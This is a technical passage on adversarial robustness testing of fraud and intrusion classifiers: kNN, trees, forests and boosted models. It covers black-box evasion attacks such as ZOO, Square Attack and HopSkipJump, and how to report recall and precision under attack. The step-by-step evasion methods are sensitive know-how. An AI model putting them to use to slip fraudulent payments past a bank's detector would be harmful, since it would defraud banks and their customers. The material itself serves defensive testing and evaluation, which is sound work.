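*Predictive Power of Nearest Neighbors Algorithm under Random Perturbation* (Xing, Song and Cheng, 2020) compares random and worst-case perturbations theoretically. It measures regret, which is the extra error rate compared with the best possible classifier on clean data. When a random perturbation is small relative to the errors kNN already makes, it has almost no effect on regret. Above a critical size, regret grows with the square of the perturbation size. Worst-case perturbations follow the same pattern but with a larger constant, because random changes in opposite directions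 mostly cancel out.

This result is compatible with the less reassuring one for fixed k, because Xing and colleagues let k grow with the dataset, assume that the class probabilities vary smoothly, and average over all records. An average error rate can hide what happens to the few fraudulent records, which are the ones a fraud team cares about. The analysis also shows a trade-off: choosing k for the best accuracy on clean records leaves the classifier sensitive to smaller perturbations than a poorly chosen k does. This is partly because a classifier with a poorly chosen k makes more errors to begin with, so a small perturbation adds relatively little.

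### How the features of a table shape the distance

Leaving a feature in raw units changes which attacks work against kNN. Suppose feature 1 in the example is an amount and the bank forgets to rescale it, so that it runs from 0 to €1,000 while feature 2 still runs from 0 to 1. Differences in the amount are now so large that feature 2 hardly affects which record is nearest, and the attacker can move it anywhere without changing the prediction. But the amount only has to fall from €750 to about €650, halfway between the lowest fraudulent amount and the highest legitimate one. That is 0.10 of the range, compared with 0.225 when both features had the same scale. The classifier now behaves like the single tree with its threshold at 0.65. Whether this helps or harms the bank depends on which feature the attacker controls.

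One-hot categories can dominate the distance in the same way. Two payments from different types of device differ in two columns, which adds 2 to their squared distance. If the numeric features run from 0 to 1, two of them together can add no more than that. Most neighbours of an Android payment will then be other Android payments. Switching to an iPhone, which Kireev and colleagues priced at ten cents, gives the fraudster's payment a largely new set of neighbours, some of which may be legitimate payments.

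Small changes to many features also add up. If a fraudulent record and a legitimate one differ by 0.1 in each of 30 features, an attacker can bring a copy of the fraud to the bisector by moving every feature 0.05 towards the legitimate record. Changing only one feature would take a move of 1.5, which is impossible if features run from 0 to 1. In a tree, by contrast, a change of 0.05 has no effect unless it crosses a threshold, but changing one feature may be enough to change the prediction. Ordinary kNN may therefore look weak against an ℓ∞ attack on all the features and strong against a fraudster who controls only two or three of them.

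Irrelevant features can let an attacker fool 1-NN with a smaller change. Suppose the bank adds a third feature, the fraction of a second in each payment's time stamp, which has nothing to do with fraud. By chance, both stored frauds have the value 0.9, the legitimate record at (0.50, 0.60) has 0.1, and x has 0.5. Although x's value is equally far from the other two, the smallest ℓ2 change that fools 1-NN falls from 0.144 to 0.052. Making the payment 0.056 seconds earlier, with no other change, is enough. The single tree's rule does not use the new feature, so it is unaffected.

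The legitimate record could also have happened to lie further away on the new feature, making the attack harder. But an attacker can choose among thousands of legitimate records, and some are likely to lie where the attack is easier. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri cite earlier work which found that attacks on nearest neighbours become more effective as the data's intrinsic dimension (the number of independent ways records vary) grows. Every column of noise adds a dimension, so removing irrelevant columns before computing distances is worthwhile even if accuracy on clean data hardly improves.

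## Attacks that use only the model's answers or a stand-in model

The exact searches need a forest's split thresholds or a kNN classifier's stored records. A tester checking a vendor's closed fraud detector has neither, and the solver can fail on a very large forest even when the tester has the whole model. Some tests must also reproduce what a real fraudster could do knowing only which payments went through. In all these cases, the tester can query the model and work from its answers, or build a surrogate and attack that instead.

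Such attacks can't prove that a record is safe. When one fails, either the model is robust or the attack was unsuitable. Unsuitable attacks are a particular risk with trees and kNN, because the output of these models stays constant across regions of the feature space, which disables some popular attacks almost completely.

### Transfer attacks with FGSM and PGD

A transfer attack has four steps:

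1. Collect records like the ones the target handles, and note the target's answer to each. An attacker who has the training data can use its labels instead.
2. Train a surrogate that has gradients, usually a small neural network, on those answers.
3. Alter the fraud with the Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM) or projected gradient descent (PGD), using the surrogate's gradient.
4. Submit the altered record to the target.

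FGSM takes a single step of size ε, as described earlier. Each of PGD's smaller steps, of size α, is:

new x′ = Proj(x′ + α · sign(gradient of the loss at x′))

Proj keeps the record within the budget.

In the two-feature example, FGSM lowers both features by ε for any smooth surrogate whose fraud score rises with each feature. At ε = 0.10, x moves from (0.75, 0.80) to (0.65, 0.70), which fools the single tree but not the forest, 1-NN or 3-NN. At ε = 0.15, it moves to (0.60, 0.65), which fools all four. The attack only needs the surrogate's gradient to have the correct sign for each feature, so even a crude copy of the target can be useful.

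Alevcan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma*, attacked a forest of 200 trees that separates malicious Windows programs from harmless ones using 30 standardised features. Their surrogate, trained on the forest's answers, was 74.0% accurate, compared with 88.2% for the forest. FGSM reached its highest success rate, 52.9%, at ε = 0.15, and PGD reached 45.2% at ε = 0.20. These rates include files that the forest misclassified before any attack. At ε = 0.15, FGSM lowered the forest's accuracy by 41 points and PGD lowered it by 32.

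Alevcan and colleagues suggest that PGD overfits its changes to the surrogate. That is plausible, but PGD's changes were also about 21% shorter in ℓ2, and the experiment included no random changes of the same size for comparison. Step size can also matter. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (Rajhans and Khawarev, July 2026), a study of cybersecurity classifiers, found PGD weaker than FGSM against a neural network when PGD took ten steps of 0.01, but stronger with steps of 0.05 or more. Ten steps of 0.01 can move a feature by at most 0.10, so the weaker version could use at most a third of the study's largest budget, 0.30.

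Transfer results for forests vary widely. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* reports that a forest still detected 100.0% of network attacks after transferred changes of 0.5 standard deviations. In *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Raj, Bastian and colleagues (2026) report a 73-point loss of accuracy at ε = 0.01. A failed transfer is weak evidence of robustness, because the surrogate may be a poor copy. For kNN, a tester who has the training data can do better than a transfer attack by smoothing the vote itself, as described in the previous section.

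### Score queries: ZOO, Square Attack and SimBA

If the target returns a fraud score, the attacker can observe how the score responds to changes. ZOO, short for zeroth-order optimisation, uses these responses to estimate the gradient. It raises one feature i by a small amount h and computes

slope for feature i ≈ (loss after the change − loss before it) / h

According to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), estimating one full gradient takes one query per input feature plus one for the unaltered record. That is 120,001 queries for a colour image of 200 by 200 pixels, but only 31 for a payment record with 30 features.

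The single tree in the example illustrates the problem with trees. It gives a fraud score of 1 when feature 1 exceeds 0.65 and 0 otherwise. At x, feature 1 is 0.75. With h = 0.001, ZOO compares the scores at 0.750 and 0.751. Both are 1, so the estimated slope is zero. It is also zero if ZOO steps down to 0.749 or changes feature 2 by any amount. These estimates don't show ZOO which way to move, although lowering feature 1 by 0.10 would change the tree's prediction. The score of 3-NN with equal votes is also flat, staying at two thirds for every change smaller than 0.167.

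Other score-based attacks avoid this by taking larger steps. *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2021) describes gradient-estimating and random-search attacks in terms of the same quantity, f(x + μu) − f(x), which is the change in the score after a step of size μ in direction u. A gradient-estimating attack divides this difference by μ to get a slope. A random-search attack keeps the step if it moves the score the right way and otherwise tries another. Random search doesn't need a tiny μ, so its steps can be large enough to leave the leaf.

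Square Attack is a random search of this kind. On images, it changes square patches of pixels. A row of features has no patches, so the attack amounts to moving random groups of features to the ends of their permitted ranges and keeping the changes that help. At ε = 0.10, half of the possible first moves that change both features lower feature 1 to 0.65, which immediately fools the single tree.

The SimBA-style search visits the features one at a time in random order. It tries adding and subtracting ε, and keeps a change if the fraud score falls. The search fails when two features must change together. Suppose a tree passes only records with both features at or below 0.65. With ε = 0.15, lowering either feature of x alone leaves the score at 1, so SimBA keeps neither change, although making both would succeed. Zhang and colleagues found a similar weakness when they started from a successful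 attack and shrank it one feature at a time. The resulting changes were about 22% larger than LT-Attack's on boosted trees for the HIGGS data, and about twice as large on handwritten digits.

### Label queries: Boundary and HopSkipJump

A fraudster usually learns only whether a payment went through. The Boundary attack starts from a record that the target passes and takes random steps towards the fraud, keeping those that stay on the legitimate side. HopSkipJump replaces most of this wandering with three steps that it repeats:

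1. Search by halving between the fraud and a passed record until the boundary is located.
2. Try small random changes around that point, and use the answers to estimate which direction leads away from the boundary into the legitimate region.
3. Step in that direction, then search back towards the fraud.

On the same single tree, the attack starts from the legitimate record at (0.50, 0.60). A binary search along the line to x finds the boundary at (0.65, 0.72), an ℓ2 distance of 0.128 from x. Of the random changes tried around this point, only those that lower feature 1 get the record passed, so the estimated direction is to lower feature 1. A step to (0.60, 0.72) and another binary search toward x lead to (0.65, 0.747), which is 0.113 from x. Further rounds approach the true minimum of 0.100. The attack never uses the slope of the score, so the flat score within a leaf doesn't stop it, and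 it works on kNN for the same reason.

*Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack* (2018) searches for the direction in which the distance to the decision boundary is smallest. This distance usually varies continuously even when the model's output does not. The paper applies the method to boosted trees as well as neural networks.

On large ensembles, label-query attacks can stop at a change much larger than the smallest one that causes a misclassification. A forest's decision boundary is made of flat steps, and at an inner corner every small move either undoes the misclassification or takes the record further from the original. In tests by Zhang and colleagues on boosted trees, HopSkipJump's average ℓ∞ change was 15% above the exact minimum on breast-cancer, 2.6 times the minimum on covtype and about 29 times on webspam, so relying on the attack would have overstated the models' robustness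 by the same amounts.

For a record with 30 changeable features, the attacks compare as follows:

| Attack | What the attacker needs | Queries per record |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer | The target's answers on many records, or its training data | One, to check the result |
| ZOO | Scores | 31 per gradient, or 60 if it steps both ways |
| Square Attack | Scores | Set by the tester, for example 150 |
| SimBA-style search | Scores | Up to 60 per pass |
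| Boundary | Labels | One per trial step, usually over many steps |
| HopSkipJump | Labels | 100 to 632 per round in the tests by Zhang and colleagues |

The number of queries also affects how much risk an attack poses. If each query is an attempted payment, a bank may block the card long before HopSkipJump finishes its first round. With a surrogate model, the attacker does most of the work where the bank can't see it.

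### How ZOO made XGBoost look robust

Rajhans and Khawarev tested random forests and XGBoost on four security datasets: phishing web addresses (48 features), UNSW-NB15 network traffic (43), NF-ToN-IoT traffic from connected devices (10) and HIKARI-2021 encrypted traffic (83). They standardised the features and let the attacks change all of them, using ten values of ε from 0 to 0.30 standard deviations. Their robustness index is the average accuracy over this range:

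RI = (1 / ε_max) × the area under the curve of accuracy against ε, from 0 to ε_max

A model whose accuracy fell steadily from 100% to zero would score 0.5.

| Dataset | Model | Accuracy before attack | RI, ZOO | RI, Square Attack | RI, HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | Forest | 0.977 | 0.915 | 0.793 | 0.805 |
| Phishing | XGBoost | 0.981 | 0.980 | 0.362 | 0.653 |
| UNSW-NB15 | Forest | 0.964 | 0.806 | 0.184 | 0.844 |
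| UNSW-NB15 | XGBoost | 0.974 | 0.886 | 0.299 | 0.806 |
| NF-ToN-IoT | Forest | 0.998 | 0.679 | 0.482 | 0.517 |
| NF-ToN-IoT | XGBoost | 0.998 | 0.973 | 0.460 | 0.516 |
| HIKARI-2021 | Forest | 0.998 | 0.654 | 0.492 | 0.619 |
| HIKARI-2021 | XGBoost | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.438 | 0.894 |

On phishing data, XGBoost scored 0.980 under ZOO, almost the same as its accuracy without an attack, but only 0.362 under Square Attack. The random forest scored 0.915 under ZOO and 0.793 under Square Attack, so a tester who ran only ZOO would have chosen XGBoost, the weaker model under Square Attack. Forests were not consistently safer, however. On UNSW-NB15, the forest scored only 0.184 under Square Attack, below XGBoost, and on the other two datasets the models were close.

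ZOO results can be as misleading for a random forest as for XGBoost. In Rajhans and Khawarev's table, the forest's indices under ZOO and Square Attack differ by 0.622 on UNSW-NB15, and XGBoost's differ by 0.618 on phishing. (The text twice gives the forest's ZOO index on UNSW-NB15 as 0.949, but the table has 0.806.) The paper presents ZOO's failure mainly as a problem with XGBoost, arguing that averaging gives the forest smoother boundaries, but a forest's output is also flat within each region. ZOO may do better against forests because they have more thresholds for a small step to cross. On phishing and UNSW-NB15, the forest's trees were up to 12 splits deep and XGBoost's up to six.

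The paper also suggests that ZOO works better on forests when there are fewer features, which would explain the forest's low ZOO index of 0.679 on NF-ToN-IoT. However, the index was even lower on HIKARI-2021, which has the most features, and this counts against the explanation.

Two further experiments tested whether ZOO was failing for lack of queries. On phishing data, XGBoost's index stayed at 0.970 whether ZOO estimated slopes for 12% of the features or for all of them, and at 0.920 whether it took 20 steps or 200. The forest's index fell slightly, from 0.957 to 0.926 with more features and from 0.843 to 0.820 with more steps. On UNSW-NB15, covering more features lowered XGBoost's index from 0.964 to 0.852, still far above its score under Square Attack. More queries therefore don't solve the problem. A wider finite-difference step might, but neither experiment varied it.

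The main figures come from single runs on 300 test records, or 120 for HopSkipJump. An accuracy near 50% is therefore uncertain by about 6 points with 300 records and 9 points with 120. The gap between ZOO and Square Attack on XGBoost is much larger, averaging between 0.53 and 0.58 on each dataset over five repeated runs, with little variation. The query budgets favoured ZOO, which used 20 × (number of features + 1) queries at each ε, or 980 on phishing data, while Square Attack used 150. HopSkipJump's eight rounds with 20 random trials each were a small budget for 43 or 83 features, so its high scores on UNSW-NB15 and HIKARI-2021 probably reflect an unfinished search.

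It is less clear what the index means for fraud. The forest's accuracy on UNSW-NB15 fell almost to zero at the larger budgets, which can happen only if the attack also makes harmless traffic look malicious, and a real intruder has no reason to do that. The study did not require the altered records to obey any consistency rules, and it did not include kNN.

Silva and colleagues found that ZOO also failed on CatBoost, another boosted ensemble. Their model classified network traffic from two numeric and two categorical features. ZOO changed none of its 1,000 predictions, while HopSkipJump with validity rules changed 42.9%. A2PM, an attack designed for tables that tries valid combinations of categories and changes numbers by up to 20%, changed 89.2% and took 0.17 seconds for the whole set.

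### Trying values on either side of each threshold

A tester who can read the model's thresholds does not need to guess how large a step to take. The tree-aware search in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* works as follows:

1. For one changeable feature, list the model's thresholds between x − ε and x + ε.
2. Score the record with that feature just below and just above each threshold, and at both ends of the range.
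3. Keep the value with the lowest score and go on to the next feature.
4. Go through all the features three times.

With ε = 0.15 in the example forest, feature 1 can range from 0.60 to 0.90, which includes the thresholds at 0.60 and 0.65. The fraud score is 1.00 just above 0.65, 0.67 at 0.65 and 0.33 at 0.60. The search keeps 0.60, where the forest already misclassifies the input at a cut-off of 0.5.

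Because the score is constant between neighbouring thresholds, trying both sides of each one finds the best value for that feature exactly. It also finds the narrow dips, or glitches, that a search of the two ends can miss. But the experiment tested at most 24 thresholds per feature, chosen at random when there were more. In the earlier example of a hundred trees with thresholds 0.001 apart, about 170 thresholds per feature would be within reach at a budget of 0.1. The search still changes one feature at a time, so it can miss attacks that need two changes at once.

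### What changes when fraud is rare

Most attack software treats a record as legitimate when its fraud probability is below 0.5. Banks often set a much lower threshold, so the attack stops too early. Cartella and colleagues encountered this problem in 2021 with their XGBoost loan detector, which flags scores above 0.192. The application in the earlier example scored 0.275, so standard software would have treated it as accepted before making any changes. In their original form, Boundary, HopSkipJump and ZOO all had a success rate of 0%, which rose to 100% when they used the detector's actual threshold.

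For ZOO, the loss function had to change too. With p for the fraud probability, τ for the operating threshold and an optional safety margin left out, the two versions are:

- Standard: max(log p − log(1 − p), 0)
- Adjusted: max(p − τ, 0)

At p = 0.30 the standard loss is already zero, so continuing the ZOO attack cannot reduce it further. The adjusted loss is 0.108 and reaches zero only when the detector would accept the application.

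Attack software can wrongly report success against a kNN classifier if it uses a different cut-off from the bank's. Suppose a bank flags any payment with at least two frauds among its five nearest neighbours. A payment with exactly two scores 0.4 and is flagged, but software with a fixed cut-off of 0.5 would treat it as unflagged and report a successful attack before changing any feature. Rare fraud also makes surrogates harder to train. At a fraud rate of 0.17%, 10,000 randomly chosen payments contain only about 17 frauds from which a surrogate can learn the decision boundary.

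Cartella and colleagues also corrected invalid values and locked four fields that an applicant could not edit, including age and credit history. Before the corrections, 87% of the values HopSkipJump produced were unrealistic, and it changed 159 non-editable fields across the test applications before the lock. All three attacks still succeeded every time with both rules in place. The team also penalized changes more heavily in fields that human investigators are likely to check, which reduced the number of such fields that Boundary altered from 592 to 214.

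ZOO's perfect score against XGBoost here conflicts with its failure in the July 2026 study. A wider finite-difference step or the mostly categorical loan data might explain the difference, but neither study tested these explanations. ZOO can work against trees, but its failure does not show that a model is robust.

### A label-query attack designed for tables

*Boundary on the Table* (Kazoom, Ratzabi and colleagues, September 2025) adapts the label-query approach to mixed numeric and categorical data. The attack ranks features by SHAP values, which estimate how much each feature contributed to a prediction, and changes the influential ones until the label flips. It then halves the distance back to the boundary and moves features back towards their original values where doing so keeps the new label.

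They tested five classical models: logistic regression, a decision tree, a random forest, XGBoost and CatBoost. On credit card applications, the attack succeeded on 95.7% of records against the decision tree and 95.9% against the forest. On three small datasets it succeeded every time against all five. They did not test kNN. The 55.5% success rate listed for kNN in their comparison comes from a 2021 study that used a different attack.

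These rates are hard to interpret because the results do not include the size of the changes. An attack with no firm limit on that size can nearly always succeed by turning one record into another. On the tic-tac-toe data, changing a square can change who has won, so a new prediction may well be correct. The tables also list iterations, up to ten per record, rather than queries. Computing SHAP values normally requires the model's scores or internals, or many extra queries, so the attack may need more than the labels its description suggests.

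### A test procedure, and how to recognise a failed attack

The tester should start with the frauds that the model flags at its real operating threshold, and apply the same threat model throughout. It makes sense to run cheap tests first:

1. Add random changes of the full permitted size, +ε or −ε on each changeable feature. This control shows how much damage needs no skill at all.
2. Transfer FGSM and PGD examples from a surrogate.
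3. Query the model directly. Use the tree-aware search if the thresholds are available, Square Attack or a SimBA-style search if only scores are, and HopSkipJump if only labels are.
4. Run an exact search on a random subsample. For 1-NN this is often fast enough to cover every fraud.

A fraud counts as missed if any valid attack gets it past the model. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* followed much the same sequence on network traffic. The table gives the share of malicious connections still detected at ε = 0.5, a budget large enough to multiply a typical feature by about five. The attacker could change 42 of the 82 features.

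| Test | Forest | XGBoost | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random signs | 100.0% | 99.9% | 96.7% |
| Transferred FGSM | 100.0% | 99.9% | 78.9% |
| Transferred PGD | 100.0% | 99.9% | 75.8% |
| SimBA-style search | 99.8% | 99.3% | 18.7% |
| Tree-aware search | 99.3% | 99.2% | not applicable |
| Exact search, certified | at least 98.8% | at least 99.3% | not applicable |

The SimBA-style search reduced the neural network's detection to 18.7% under the same rules, which shows that the search worked. Without that comparison, the trees' detection rates near 100% could have meant that the attack did nothing. The exact search then confirmed the trees' robustness on a sample of up to 200 connections per type of attack. The paper suggests, without testing this, that many of the trees' splits use features the attacker could not change. The low operating threshold, set to flag 1% of harmless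 traffic, may also have helped, since an attacker would have to lower the score a long way to avoid detection.

When no exact result is available, several signs point to a failed attack:

- The records have hardly changed. In the CatBoost test by Silva and colleagues, the average size of ZOO's changes was zero.
- The attack does no better than random changes of the same size.
- An attack with less information does better. On phishing data, HopSkipJump saw only labels but reduced XGBoost's index to 0.653, while ZOO saw scores and left it at 0.980.
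- More queries or a larger budget make no difference, even when the budget is large enough to turn a fraud into a copy of a legitimate record.

High success rates also need checking. Without validity rules, HopSkipJump changed 81.8% of the CatBoost model's predictions, partly by putting values as high as 247,739 into columns that can hold only 0 or 1.

Averaging over attacks hides both kinds of failure. Silva and colleagues combine their results into a robustness score from 0 to 100. With attacks suited to tables, the CatBoost model averaged 65, which they class as "robust", because the average included attacks that had barely worked. It scored 13 when only the most effective attack for each aim was counted.

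## Measuring accuracy, precision and recall on the minority class under attack

An attack succeeds or fails on individual records, but a fraud team needs to know how many frauds will get through in total and how many of its alerts will still be worth investigating. The team can estimate both from recall and precision, but only if the test alters the right records.

### Whose records change

A fraudster disguises frauds and leaves other people's payments alone. The false positives therefore stay as they were, and only the true positives fall. If P is the number of frauds, r′ the recall under attack and FP the number of false positives on clean data, then

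precision under attack = r′P / (r′P + FP)

Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 payments are fraudulent, and that a classifier detects 900 of them and wrongly flags 100 legitimate payments.

| | Frauds detected | False positives | Recall | Precision | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 900 | 100 | 0.90 | 0.900 | 0.90 | 99.80% |
| Half of the detected frauds evade | 450 | 100 | 0.45 | 0.818 | 0.58 | 99.35% |
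| Eight in nine evade | 100 | 100 | 0.10 | 0.500 | 0.17 | 99.00% |
| Half evade, and 5% of legitimate payments look fraudulent | 450 | 4,950 | 0.45 | 0.083 | 0.14 | 94.50% |

When recall halves, precision falls by eight points and accuracy by less than half a point. At a recall of 0.10, accuracy is the same as for a rule that flags nothing. The team might first notice the drop in alerts, from 1,000 to 550 when recall halves. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* reports such counts, along with precision, recall and F1 for both classes. It codes loan defaults as class 0, so a reader who assumed class 1 was the risky one would use the wrong recall.

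In the last row, the attack also changes legitimate payments. Precision collapses, although no more fraud gets through. An attacker might want to overwhelm investigators with false alarms, but this is a different aim from evading detection and requires control over other people's payments. Many experiments nevertheless alter every test record in whichever direction makes the prediction wrong. When most records are legitimate, the resulting accuracy mainly reflects false alarms. A tester who cares about both threats should report recall with only the frauds altered and the false-positive rate with only the legitimate records altered.

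Combined figures can hide which class a classifier gets wrong. Raj and colleagues reported that their random forest's accuracy on an intrusion-detection test set fell from 99.98% to 26.8% when all 246,283 connections were altered. Harmless traffic makes up 26.9% of that test set, so a classifier that called everything harmless would have an accuracy of 0.269 and a weighted F1 (the average over classes, weighted by their size) of 0.114. The forest scored 0.268 and 0.116, so it probably labelled nearly all traffic harmless, missing almost every intrusion but raising few false alarms. The paper states instead that the classification of benign traffic failed. A confusion matrix under attack would show which account is correct.

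### Checking a published result

The precision formula can also be used to check reported figures. *Foe for Fraud* used the public card dataset, which has 492 frauds among 284,807 transactions, and held out a fifth of it for testing, so the test set should contain about 98 frauds. The attack altered frauds that a logistic regression had detected.

| Logistic regression | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
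| Recall | 0.92 | 0.56 |
| Precision | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Accuracy | 0.99 | 0.99 |

A recall of 0.92 means about 90 detected frauds, and a precision of 0.17 implies about 440 false positives. If false positives stay at 440 and only 55 frauds are detected, precision is 55 / (55 + 440) = 0.111, which matches the reported value. Precision fell by almost the same proportion as recall because false positives far outnumbered detected frauds. The number of missed frauds rose from about 8 to 43, but accuracy did not change when rounded to two decimal places.

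The experimenters then tested a random forest on the 36 altered frauds that had evaded the logistic regression. The forest missed 34 of them, or 94%, with a 95% interval of roughly 82% to 98%. This share is not the forest's recall under attack, because the experimenters never tested the forest on the altered frauds that the logistic regression still caught. If the forest had detected all 34 before the attack, its recall would have fallen from 0.95 to about 0.6 or lower.

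The forest's figures before the attack contradict each other. The study reports a precision of 1.00 and a recall of 0.95, but its confusion matrix shows 96 detected frauds, no missed frauds and five false positives, which would make recall 1.00 and precision 0.95. The most likely explanation is that the matrix's rows and columns are swapped and the forest missed five of 101 frauds. A total of 101 also fits the logistic regression, where detecting 93 frauds before the attack and 57 after it gives recalls of 0.92 and 0.56, a difference of exactly 36 frauds. These checks take a few minutes and are worth making on other studies, since the Ethereum phishing study also has flawed tables.

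The attack was large, moving all 30 features by 2.2, which gives an ℓ0 size of 30 and an ℓ2 size of about 12. It therefore changed every column of the card transaction used earlier to compare measures of size, not only the ten counted there.

With steps larger than 2.2, recall stayed at 0.56. The study suggests that larger changes make the frauds unrealistic, or move them so far past the decision boundary that further movement has no effect. Neither explanation fits logistic regression, because its score depends on a weighted sum of the features. A longer step in the same direction always lowers that sum further, so every fraud should eventually evade detection. Rounding could be the cause. If a fraud scores so close to 1 that the computer stores exactly 1, the gradient becomes zero and the Fast Gradient Sign Method leaves the record unchanged. In that case, 0.56 overstates how well the model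 resists the attack.

### Fixing the threshold and the denominator

A tester can raise recall under attack by lowering the operating threshold. The fair procedure is to choose a false-positive rate the bank accepts, find the threshold that produces it on clean validation data, and keep that threshold fixed during the attack. Resetting it afterwards would assume that the bank already knows which records the attacker altered.

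The chosen false-positive rate also has to account for how rare fraud is. With 170 frauds among 100,000 payments, a rate of 1% produces about 1,000 false alarms, so at most 15% of alerts could be real. The classifier in the worked example has a rate of about 0.1%.

*The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (Roy, 2026) shows how much the threshold matters even without an attack. One boosted model predicted which customers would leave a telephone company. Its cheapest threshold is based on the assumption that a retention offer costs $50 and losing a customer costs two years of their payments.

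| How the threshold was chosen | Threshold | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software default | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.65 |
| Highest F1 | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| Lowest cost | 0.04 | 0.99 | 0.35 |

Lowering a score to 0.04 is generally harder for an attacker than lowering it to 0.50, so two studies of the same model could reach quite different conclusions about its robustness if they use different decision thresholds.

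The denominator can mislead just as easily. Silva and colleagues note that there is no universal robustness metric for models under attack. Many studies report the attack success rate, s, which is the share of detected frauds that evade detection once altered. With r for recall on clean data, recall under attack is

r′ = r × (1 − s)

Suppose model A detects 90% of frauds and the attack succeeds on 50% of those, while model B detects 40% and the attack succeeds on 20% of those. Under attack, model A still catches 45% of all frauds and model B only 32%, even though model B looks more robust by attack success rate. Recall under attack should therefore be computed over all frauds, not just those the model detected before the attack. A fraud the model missed before the attack still counts as missed, even if an alteration gets it flagged, because the fraudster could have submitted it unaltered.

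### Curves instead of single budgets

Which of two models has higher recall can change as the budget ε grows, so a plot of recall against ε is more informative than recall at one budget. An exact attack finds the smallest successful change for each fraud, so one search per fraud is enough to produce the whole curve. Recall at ε is the share of all frauds that the model flags on clean data and whose smallest successful change is larger than ε. With an inexact attack, the tester should count a success at one budget as a success at every larger budget, because a change that works within 0.1 is also allowed within 0.2. Otherwise, measured recall may appear to rise as ε grows.

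*Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* plots accuracy against the size of the perturbation. On breast cancer data, two boosted models trained to resist attacks took larger changes to fool, on average, than an ordinary model did. But the averages don't show that both had fallen to 0% accuracy at an ℓ∞ distance of 0.5, while fooling the ordinary model on its most resistant record took a change of 0.61.

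### How many frauds the test contains

A recall based on few frauds is uncertain, and the tester should say by how much. The Wilson interval works well for small samples. If the model detects a share p of n frauds, the 95% interval is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

For a model that detects half of the frauds under attack, it gives:

| Frauds in the test set | 95% interval for recall |
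|---|---|
| 10 | 24% to 76% |
| 98 | 40% to 60% |
| 1,000 | 47% to 53% |

The first row is a realistic case. Zeng and colleagues used a tenth of the public card dataset to save computing time and tested on a fifth of that, so their test set held about ten frauds. Their main measure is PR-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve. Over three runs, their neural network's PR-AUC was 0.683 ± 0.189 before the attack and 0.598 ± 0.262 after it. The drop is much smaller than the variation between runs, and they note that three runs may be too few for such data.

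The Wilson interval accounts only for chance in which frauds end up in the test set. Retraining on several splits shows how much the model varies. When two classifiers are tested on the same frauds, counting the frauds that only one of them misses is a better comparison than checking whether their intervals overlap, because some frauds are easy or hard for both.

### Comparing scores with the right baseline

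Accuracy means little without the share of the largest class. *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles* trained three random forests on ijcnn1, where 90.5% of test records are negative. The paper gives accuracy and false-positive rates, which together with the class shares determine recall.

| Training method | Accuracy | False-positive rate | Recall on the rare class (calculated) | Average smallest ℓ∞ change |
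|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.9% | 1.50% | 92% | 0.028 |
| Earlier robust method | 93.9% | 0.78% | 43% | 0.054 |
| The paper's method | 92.3% | 0.08% | 19% | 0.111 |

The forest that looks almost four times as robust as the ordinary one detects about a fifth of the rare class. Its robustness score is the smallest change that flips a prediction, averaged over 100 shuffled test records, about 90 of which would be negative. The score therefore mostly measures how hard it is to cause a false alarm. The paper acknowledges that this forest seldom predicts the rare class, which helps it do well on that measure. Averaging over rare-class records alone would have been more informative.

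PR-AUC avoids this problem but has baselines of its own. If π is the share of positive records, a random ranking scores about π, and the worst possible ranking scores about

1 + (1 − π) × ln(1 − π) / π

In the Lending Club data that Zeng and colleagues used, 20% of loans are defaults, so a random ranking has a PR-AUC of about 0.20 and the worst possible ranking about 0.11. Their neural network's PR-AUC fell from 0.308 to 0.105 under attack, which means nearly every default now ranked below nearly every sound loan, even though the score was still a third of its original value.

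PR-AUC also measures how well a model ranks records rather than the decisions a bank acts on. On the card data, the average PR-AUC fell by 12.5% even though the attack changed no predictions. A model can also rank records well overall and still detect few frauds at the bank's threshold. PR-AUC is useful for comparing models before anyone has chosen a threshold, but it can't replace recall at the threshold the bank will use.

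When there are several classes, weighted averages hide poor results on the rare ones. Weighted recall equals accuracy, because weighting each class's recall by its share of the records gives the share of all records classified correctly. Macro F1, the unweighted average of the classes' F1 scores, counts every class equally. On unaltered traffic, the forest of Raj and colleagues had a weighted F1 of 1.000, but its macro F1 works out at 0.914. Their main neural network had a weighted F1 of 0.992 and a macro F1 of 0.857, which was lower largely because the network's F1 on one kind of flooding attack was 0.343.

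Macro F1 can be fragile for the same reason. One of the 12 classes, ARP spoofing, has a single test record, so classifying that record correctly could raise the forest's macro F1 by up to 0.083. It is best to report each class separately with its number of test records, and to exclude classes with only a handful of records from the average.

### Why oversampling before the split inflates every figure

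Because fraud is rare, many teams balance their training data. Random oversampling copies existing frauds. SMOTE, the synthetic minority oversampling technique, creates new ones at random points on the line between a fraud and one of its nearest neighbours among the frauds. Class weights leave the data unchanged and make errors on frauds count more during training. Teams that resample have to split the data into training and test sets first, then resample only the training set.

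Oversampling the whole dataset before splitting it lets test records leak into training. A synthetic fraud in the training set may be interpolated from a test fraud, so the model trains on data similar to the record it is tested on. Roy found that about 36% of the synthetic training records were interpolations of test records.

It also changes the mix of the test set. With r for recall, f for the false-positive rate and π for the share of frauds,

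precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

The logistic regression in *Foe for Fraud* had a recall of 0.92 and a false-positive rate of about 0.8%, which gave a precision of 0.17 on real data. With the same error rates, its precision would be 0.99 on a test set that was half fraud. *Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2025) tested its models on one set with 123 real frauds and on a balanced set with 71,079 mostly synthetic frauds. It calls performance on the balanced set idealised and warns that deployment requires attention to precision.

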